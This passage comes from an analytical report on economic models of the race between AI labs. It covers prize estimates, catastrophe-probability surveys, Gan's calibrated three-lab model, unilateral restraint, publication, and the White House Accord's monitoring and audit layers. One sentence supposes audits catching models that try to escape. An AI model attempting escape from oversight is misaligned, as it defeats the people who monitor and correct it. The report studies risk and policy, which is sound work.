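The index fell by the same amount both times, but different firms fell most. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI's comparable model cost $15, and it reported very low training costs. Investors concluded that AI might need fewer chips, so Nvidia fell most. Kimi K3's prices were much closer to those of frontier models. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese labs that also published their models' weights and had little else to sell, fell most after its release. Zhipu had the highest-scoring open model until that week.

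Taboga reports raw price changes and does not try to isolate the effect of either release. Both releases came during an earnings season, and the second also coincided with a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The price changes are what one might expect from a race in which a new leader takes most from the firm it displaces, but Taboga does not claim that they show this.

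He also argues that big American companies lost less because customers also care whether a service fits their other software, has enough capacity and comes from a company they trust. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions soon after the launch because it couldn't serve everyone. The prize for a better model may therefore be small for a lab without the chips to serve it to customers.

### The prize nobody has observed

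In the takeoff models, the prize is what a lab gains by leading when AI can do the work of the best human experts. Today's evidence comes from products that all still need people to direct them. Leads between these products are a few months, and the labs that fall behind keep selling.

Share prices don't get around this. A private funding round in May valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so a fall of 1.8 percent is about $17 billion. If that loss reflects a worse chance of winning, it equals the drop in the chance multiplied by the prize. A one-point drop would imply a prize of $1.7 trillion, and a ten-point drop would imply $170 billion. The price change alone can't tell them apart. (The futures also trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few traders may be able to move the price.)

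Prices also average over very different futures. Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation* reports that Damodaran's scenarios for Anthropic run from minus $373 billion to $4.04 trillion, and all of them describe a company selling software in a normal economy. A lab's leaders may expect much more from winning, such as influence over how the technology develops, or less, if they think a government would take control. Neither expectation shows up in sales. Structural estimation could in principle recover these beliefs, but only after the researcher has assumed how the leaders think the race works, and in the earlier example one wrong assumption tripled the estimated prize.

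### How likely a catastrophe is

No proxy exists for the probability of catastrophe, so modelers rely on judgment. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median answer for human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. In a 2022 tournament that Karger and colleagues describe in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), AI experts gave a median of 3 percent for extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, gave 0.38 percent. The two groups argued for months but barely changed their estimates. The AI Futures Project's worked example uses a much higher figure, 75 percent, which Gan treats as the top of a range that starts at 25 percent.

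Much of this spread arises because the estimates are of different things. Survey respondents estimate the chance of disaster by any route, whether or not labs race. The worked example assumes that AI can already automate its own engineering and that nobody slows down. Someone who sees a 20 percent chance of such a race, a 25 percent chance that the race would end in catastrophe, and no other danger would answer 5 percent in a survey. A modeler who used that 5 percent as the risk from a race would understate the person's estimate of that risk by a factor of five.

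The rest is real disagreement, and the surveys predate the systems of 2025 and 2026. In the two-by-two example with a varying chance of disaster, chances of 3, 40 and 75 percent would each produce a different game. Two other inputs are also judgments. Forecasts of the takeoff's length have medians between 9 and 18 months, and the hacking probabilities of Landolt and colleagues came from a language model playing the role of experts.

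In the table, "measured" means someone counted or recorded the quantity itself, "inferred" means the figure depends on further assumptions, and "judged" means it is based on opinion.

| Parameter | Observable proxy | Latest value | Date | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lead of closed over open models | dates of equal benchmark scores | 93 days, or 4.4 months | December and September 2026 | measured, for public models |
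| Lead among closed labs | order of benchmark scores | changes from release to release | 2026 | inferred |
| Number of close rivals | labs within a chosen lag | two level, at least three within four months | July 2026 | inferred |
| Growth of compute | chip stock | 3.3-fold a year | 2026 | inferred |
| Growth of one lab's compute bill | Anthropic's accounts | fourfold in a year | mid-2026 | measured |
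| Compute for paying customers | Anthropic's accounts | at most 27% | first half of 2026 | measured, as an upper limit |
| Compute for safety | labels on research work | 6% of research compute | one week in 2026 | inferred |
| Return to research | efficiency growth ÷ effort growth | about 1, range 0.8 to 2.1 | September 2026 | inferred |
| Discount rate | cost of capital, debt yields | 8.5% to above 10% a year | October–November 2026 | inferred |
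| Lag from internal to public model | GPT-4's training and release dates | 7 months | 2022–2023 | measured once, judged for today |
| Prize at today's capability | revenue, switching, prices, share values | no single figure | 2025–2026 | inferred |
| Prize at much higher capability | none | none | none | judged |
| Length of the takeoff | none | medians of 9 to 18 months | 2026 | judged |
| Probability of catastrophe | none | 0.38% to 75%, for different questions | 2022–2026 | judged |

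## A full calibration and what it can identify, November 2026

Gan assigns a value to every parameter in a model of a race between three labs, including the value of the prize and the chance of catastrophe. He then compares the labs' speed with the speed they would choose under one common rule, and estimates how much of the difference comes from competition for the prize.

The model covers what he calls the takeoff period. It begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

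### From research to risk

Each lab has computing power K, which doubles every six months, and spends a constant share x of it on capability research. Capability F runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end:

speed of F = φ(F) × √(x × K)

Because of the square root, a lab has to quadruple its research compute to double its speed. φ(F) is the productivity of research at capability F. It rises tenfold over the period, because better models help to build the next ones. With Gan's numbers, the takeoff period lasts

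T(x) = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5 ÷ x)) months

A lab that spends half its compute on research finishes in 18 months, and one that spends a quarter finishes in 22.1 months. The delay is only about four months partly because the slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches each level.

Safety knowledge S grows by σ = 0.086 a month if the lab spends 5 percent of its compute on safety. The hazard is

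hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of F] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in use, which adds up month by month. The danger of training a stronger model, k(F), adds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. A year of safety knowledge multiplies both dangers by 0.36.

Slower research gives knowledge more time to grow, but it also keeps each model in use for longer. If a lab cuts its research from 50 to 25 percent, it reaches the halfway point of capability after 18.8 months instead of 15.1. The extra knowledge lowers both dangers at that point by 27 percent, but the lab spends 14 percent longer around that level, so the risk incurred while passing through it falls by only 22 percent. Over the whole period, total hazard falls from 1.39 to 1.08, and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 66 percent.

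The 4.1-month delay therefore reduces total hazard by 0.31, or 7.6 percent a month. Gan calls this ratio V, the value of a month, when the delay is very small. V is 8.3 percent when labs spend half their compute on research and 6.8 percent when they spend a quarter. It keeps falling as they slow down, because by then knowledge has removed most of the hazard that more delay could remove.

### The racing condition

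If there is no catastrophe, every lab has a business worth B and one of them also wins a prize, Π. A catastrophe at any lab destroys everything for all of them. A lab's payoff is therefore

payoff = chance of no catastrophe × discount for time × (B + Π × chance of winning)

A lab's chance of winning follows the logit formula, in which each month of lead multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ. Suppose N labs are level and one of them considers finishing a month earlier.

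1. The hazard from its own systems rises by V. Each lab contributes one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the lab's expected payoff falls by a proportion V/N. Its rivals lose just as much, but the lab doesn't count that.
2. Its payoff arrives a month sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate, r.
3. Its chance of winning rises by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). As a proportion of its expected payoff, this is worth κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain.

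In equilibrium the loss equals the two gains. Multiplying both sides by N gives

racing labs: V = N·r + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule, every lab uses the same research share, and the rule sets it to maximize their joint payoff. If all of them finish a month earlier, no lab's chance of winning changes. The hazard rises by the full V, and the only gain is r:

common rule: V = r

Both conditions leave out harm to anyone but the labs, so the common rule is still not the best speed for the public.

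### Where the inputs come from

Four inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of proposals for regulation. Gan assumed most of the other inputs and fitted the rest so that the model reproduces its targets.

| Input | Value | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project |
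| Chance of catastrophe under a government cap on risk | 40% | AI Futures Project |
| Number of labs, N | 3 | AI Futures Project |
| Research, safety and customer shares at full speed | 50%, 5%, 45% | assumed |
| Doubling time of compute | 6 months | assumed |
| Hazard in the upper half of the capability scale | 75% of the total | assumed |
| Hazard from models in use | 50% of the total | assumed |
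| Discount rate, r | 0.25% a month | assumed |
| Prize's share of the stakes, π | 0.5 (Π = 3B) | assumed |
| Growth of safety knowledge, σ | 0.086 a month | fitted to the 40% |
| Overall level of hazard | total of 1.39 | fitted to the 75% |
| Contest sensitivity, κ | 0.075 a month | fitted to the 50% research share |

The AI Futures Project gives its figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

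The value of κ follows from the condition that labs stop at 50 percent research. The racing threshold then has to equal V at that share, which is 8.25 percent a month. N·r contributes 0.75 percentage points, so the contest has to contribute the other 7.5. Since (N − 1)π is 1, κ is 0.075. With this κ, a lab a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning, and a lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time.

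The common rule's threshold is 0.25 percent. A racing lab therefore demands 33 times as much safety for a month's delay as the labs would if they decided together.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

| Case | Research share | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
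| Two labs race | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 | 81% |

The common rule is close to a pause. At 0.06 percent of compute, capability moves only about 6 percent of the way in the first three years. But compute keeps doubling, and by the end there is nearly 2,900 times as much. The labs reach the halfway point after 64 months and cover the second half in less than five months, compared with three months at full speed. They pass through the dangerous levels almost as fast as racing labs do, but after four more years of safety research.

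The AI Futures Project objects to fixed compute shares because most of the extra time comes at low capability. It would rather slow down late, when haste is more dangerous and better AI can help with safety research. In Gan's calibration, the timing doesn't affect learning, because a month of safety research adds the same knowledge at every capability level. If researchers turned out to learn little about later systems from early safety research, the 6 percent figure would be too low.

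The 95 percent in the last row is the maximum, since safety work uses the other 5 percent of compute and none is left for customers. No lab would run that way for long. It happens in the model because the labs' payoff leaves out revenue from customers, so a lab can take compute from them without lowering its payoff.

### One lab holds back

If one lab adopts the common rule's share on its own, its rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This drop is 27 percent of the reduction that the same rule would achieve if it bound every lab. A lab that adopts a milder limit, cutting its own research to 10 percent, achieves 30 percent of the reduction that a common 10 percent limit would.

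The rivals slow down because the restrained lab will finish about four years after them and has only a 1 percent chance of winning the prize. Each rival has one serious competitor instead of two, so it gains less from speed. If the rivals had not reacted, the risk would have been about 61 percent.

The restrained lab pays for this. Gan's payoff formula gives these values, in multiples of B:

| | Restrained lab | Each rival |
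| --- | --- | --- |
| All three race | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| One lab holds back | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| Common rule | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Everyone's chance of survival rises from 25 to 43 percent and the rivals' payoffs double, but the restrained lab loses about a fifth of its own payoff. All three labs would do far better under a common rule, but they would not keep a voluntary promise to follow it. With research at 0.06 percent, a month's delay avoids a hazard of only 0.25 percent, so any lab considering its own position would speed up.

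### Publishing everything

Gan's other remedy is for every lab to publish its capability findings at once. All labs would then work from one shared frontier, so a lab could not improve its chance of the prize by moving faster. Research by any one lab would bring forward every lab's arrival and raise their shared hazard by the same proportion. Each lab would therefore weigh the full hazard against discounting alone, which gives V = r, the condition for the common rule, without anyone setting a research share.

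This result applies to complete and immediate publication. If labs delay publication or keep some research to themselves, they gain a head start and part of the contest returns. A leader also has little reason to publish voluntarily, as the model by Mladenovic and colleagues showed, so someone would have to require publication and check for hidden research. That makes publication about as hard to enforce as a limit on research shares.

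Published findings would also reach foreign labs. The AI Futures Project recommends full research transparency under an international agreement, but asks labs to publish only their safety work if the United States acts alone. It adds that the right policy for the United States alone depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

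- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they stay within their limits
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that oversees the rest

President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that he called the approach "self-policing". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the signatories agreed to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum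 standards for the controls by January 31, 2027.

None of this limits how fast labs develop. Gan therefore concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because every lab still gains as much from speeding up. This follows almost directly from his model's assumption that labs choose their speed once and never see what the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, where labs watch each other, audits could help them pace development if rivals learned the results, but the accord doesn't require anyone to publish them.

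Audits might still make development safer. To set an upper limit on how much they could reduce risk by increasing safety effort, Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent. Racing labs respond by raising research from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 54 percent. Under a common rule, the risk is 4 percent with the same safety share. If safety research instead becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk falls to 66 percent. It would fall to 63 percent if the labs did not speed up in response.

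The outcome is worse if audits make every system a little less dangerous without adding to safety knowledge, for example by catching models that try to escape. If audits cut every hazard by 8 percent, V also falls by 8 percent, so a month's delay saves less and labs speed up until V is back at the racing threshold. By Gan's figures, that happens when about 75 percent of compute goes to research, where the chance of catastrophe is 77 percent, slightly higher than before the audits. The overall risk would fall only if audits cut hazards by more than about 18 percent. Real labs would probably speed up less, since they would have to take the extra compute from paying customers.

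### How much of the race is the contest

Racing labs move faster than the common rule because they compete for the prize and because each ignores the harm its own hazard does to the other two. Gan removes these causes one at a time.

| Does speed help win the prize? | Does a lab count the harm to its rivals? | Threshold for V (a month) | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
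| yes | no | 8.25% | 50% | 75% |
| no | no | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| yes | yes | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| no | yes | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The gap in risk between racing and the common rule is 69 percentage points. Removing the contest from the full race closes 63 of them, or 91 percent. If labs first count the harm to their rivals, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap.

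Neither order is more correct. The two forces multiply each other, because a lab that counts only a third of the harm needs three times as much safety to offset any gain from speed, including the gain from the contest. Either force alone leaves research at 3 percent or less. It would therefore be misleading to say that the contest causes 91 percent of the danger, since removing the contest closes most of the gap, but a smaller change in what labs count also does.

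Gan also reports that the contest makes up 94 percent of the difference between the two thresholds. His calibration settled that figure before he solved the model, because he imposed the 50 percent research share, subtracted what discounting and the ignored harm could explain, and attributed the remainder to the contest. So κ would also include anything else that makes labs hurry, such as pride, fear of China or the need to show investors growth.

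### One equation for several unknowns

The fit determines only the product of κ and π, which is 0.0375. A prize of 2B with a κ of 0.094 gives the same race as Gan's 3B with 0.075, and so does a prize of 9B with 0.05. In these three cases, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds by 3.1, 2.5 and 1.8. Some splits of the product are ruled out, however. If the prize is only as large as B, 50 percent research is no longer an equilibrium, because a lab would do slightly better by giving up on the prize and almost stopping research.

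How rivals respond to restraint depends on the split. When one of three labs slows down a little, the others also slow down if the prize is more than 3B and speed up if it is less. Gan assumes a prize of exactly 3B. When one lab goes down to 0.06 percent, the split has a modest effect. The lab achieves about 24 percent of the common rule's gain with a prize of 2B and about 30 percent with a prize of 9B, compared with 27 percent in the baseline.

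The assumed level of risk has a much larger effect on κ. At a given research share, V is proportional to total hazard, so the safer the technology is assumed to be, the weaker the contest that explains the same speed. The next table gives the refitted κ for each level of risk.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | V at 50% research (a month) | Fitted κ | A year's lead multiplies odds by | Share of the gap closed by removing the contest first |
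| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 8.3% | 0.075 | 2.5 | 91% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 0.034 | 1.5 | 86% |
| 25% | 1.7% | 0.010 | 1.1 | 69% |
| 15% | 1.0% | 0.002 | 1.03 | 35% |
| 10% | 0.6% | no fit | – | – |

Below 11.8 percent, V is less than N·r, so discounting and the ignored harm push labs above 50 percent research even if speed does not improve their chance of winning the prize. At 25 percent, removing the contest second closes only 20 percent of the gap, and the average is 44 percent, so the ignored harm becomes the larger cause.

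Labs act on the danger they believe in, whatever the real danger is. Lab leaders would put half of all compute into research if they expected a 75 percent chance of catastrophe and valued a lead highly, but also if they expected a 12 percent chance and placed no value on a lead. We can't distinguish these cases from the research share alone, and they call for different policies. Making leads less valuable would slow the labs in the first case but not in the second, where changing labs' beliefs or liability might work.

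The 50 percent research share matters less. Anthropic's accounts suggest a higher share, but if racing labs choose 75 percent research, κ rises only to 0.082 and the risk only to 79 percent. The share of the gap attributed to the contest, when the contest is removed first, rises only to 92 percent.

### Where no fit exists

No value of κ makes 50 percent research an equilibrium if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. A shorter takeoff puts the same total hazard into fewer months, so each month with a dangerous model in use is worse and delay saves less. With a nine-month takeoff, V peaks when labs put 16 percent of their compute into research and falls as that share rises further. Fitting κ at 50 percent would then give the lab's worst choice in that range, and the lab would gain by doing either more or less research.

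This failure of the fit is awkward because 13 months is well within the range of median forecasts. If Gan keeps κ at 0.075 instead of refitting it, the model still produces results. Labs race at the 95 percent ceiling when the takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months and at 33 percent when it lasts 36 months.

The fit also depends on how much a pause reduces risk. The government cap behind the 40 percent target would reward companies for safer designs and closer monitoring as well as for going slowly, but Gan treats the whole drop from 75 to 40 percent as the effect of a 12-month pause. If the pause alone left the risk above about 49 percent, no κ would fit, so delay must account for at least three-quarters of the drop. The AI Futures Project doesn't say how much of the drop comes from delay.

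Uncertainty about the productivity of safety research also limits what a government can guarantee. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that a government can guarantee both a cap on monthly hazard and a limit on delay only if it knows a minimum value for that productivity.

### Which results survive

Racing labs go faster than labs under a common rule in every case that Gan reports. The racing threshold is above r for any prize, any κ above zero and any number of labs from two up, so racing labs go faster whenever V rises with research, which requires safety knowledge to grow fast enough with time. Risk under the common rule also stays low when the length of the takeoff changes, at 10 percent for a 9-month takeoff and 4 percent for a 36-month one. Both figures still assume that safety research pays off at a steady rate for years.

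The effect of adding labs is less certain, because it depends on how the model assigns hazard. Gan divides a fixed industry hazard equally among the labs, so each of two labs carries half of it and each of four a quarter. This is why the share of compute spent on research jumps from 11 percent with two labs to 95 percent with four. If every lab instead brings its own fixed hazard, the racing thresholds for two, three, four and five labs are 7.5, 8.3, 8.0 and 7.5 percent a month. Two labs would then spend roughly a third of their compute on research, and labs would work less hard once there were more than three. Total risk still rises with the number of labs in the cases he calculated, because more labs could cause a disaster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found more danger with more firms, but they divided a fixed pool of resources among the firms.

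American labs could not take 69 months and stay ahead of a foreign rival unless the rival slowed down too. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a follower starts six months behind the leader and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would catch up in 12 months, so American labs that took 51 extra months would lose their lead long before they finished. The row of the results table with at most 12 months' delay is closer to what one country could do alone, and the risk in that row is 47 percent instead of 6 percent.

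Even that figure counts only the danger from the country's own labs. Gan finds that while the follower races, two of the AI Futures Project's proposals lower the risk from the leader's labs but raise the risk for the world. One is a monthly cap on risk, and the other is a rule that labs do research only with older models. Both slow the leader late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability. Minimum compute shares for customers and safety, which are closer to the common rule, spread the delay over the whole period. The late slowdown that the AI Futures Project prefers for domestic safety is therefore riskier for the world while another country is still racing.
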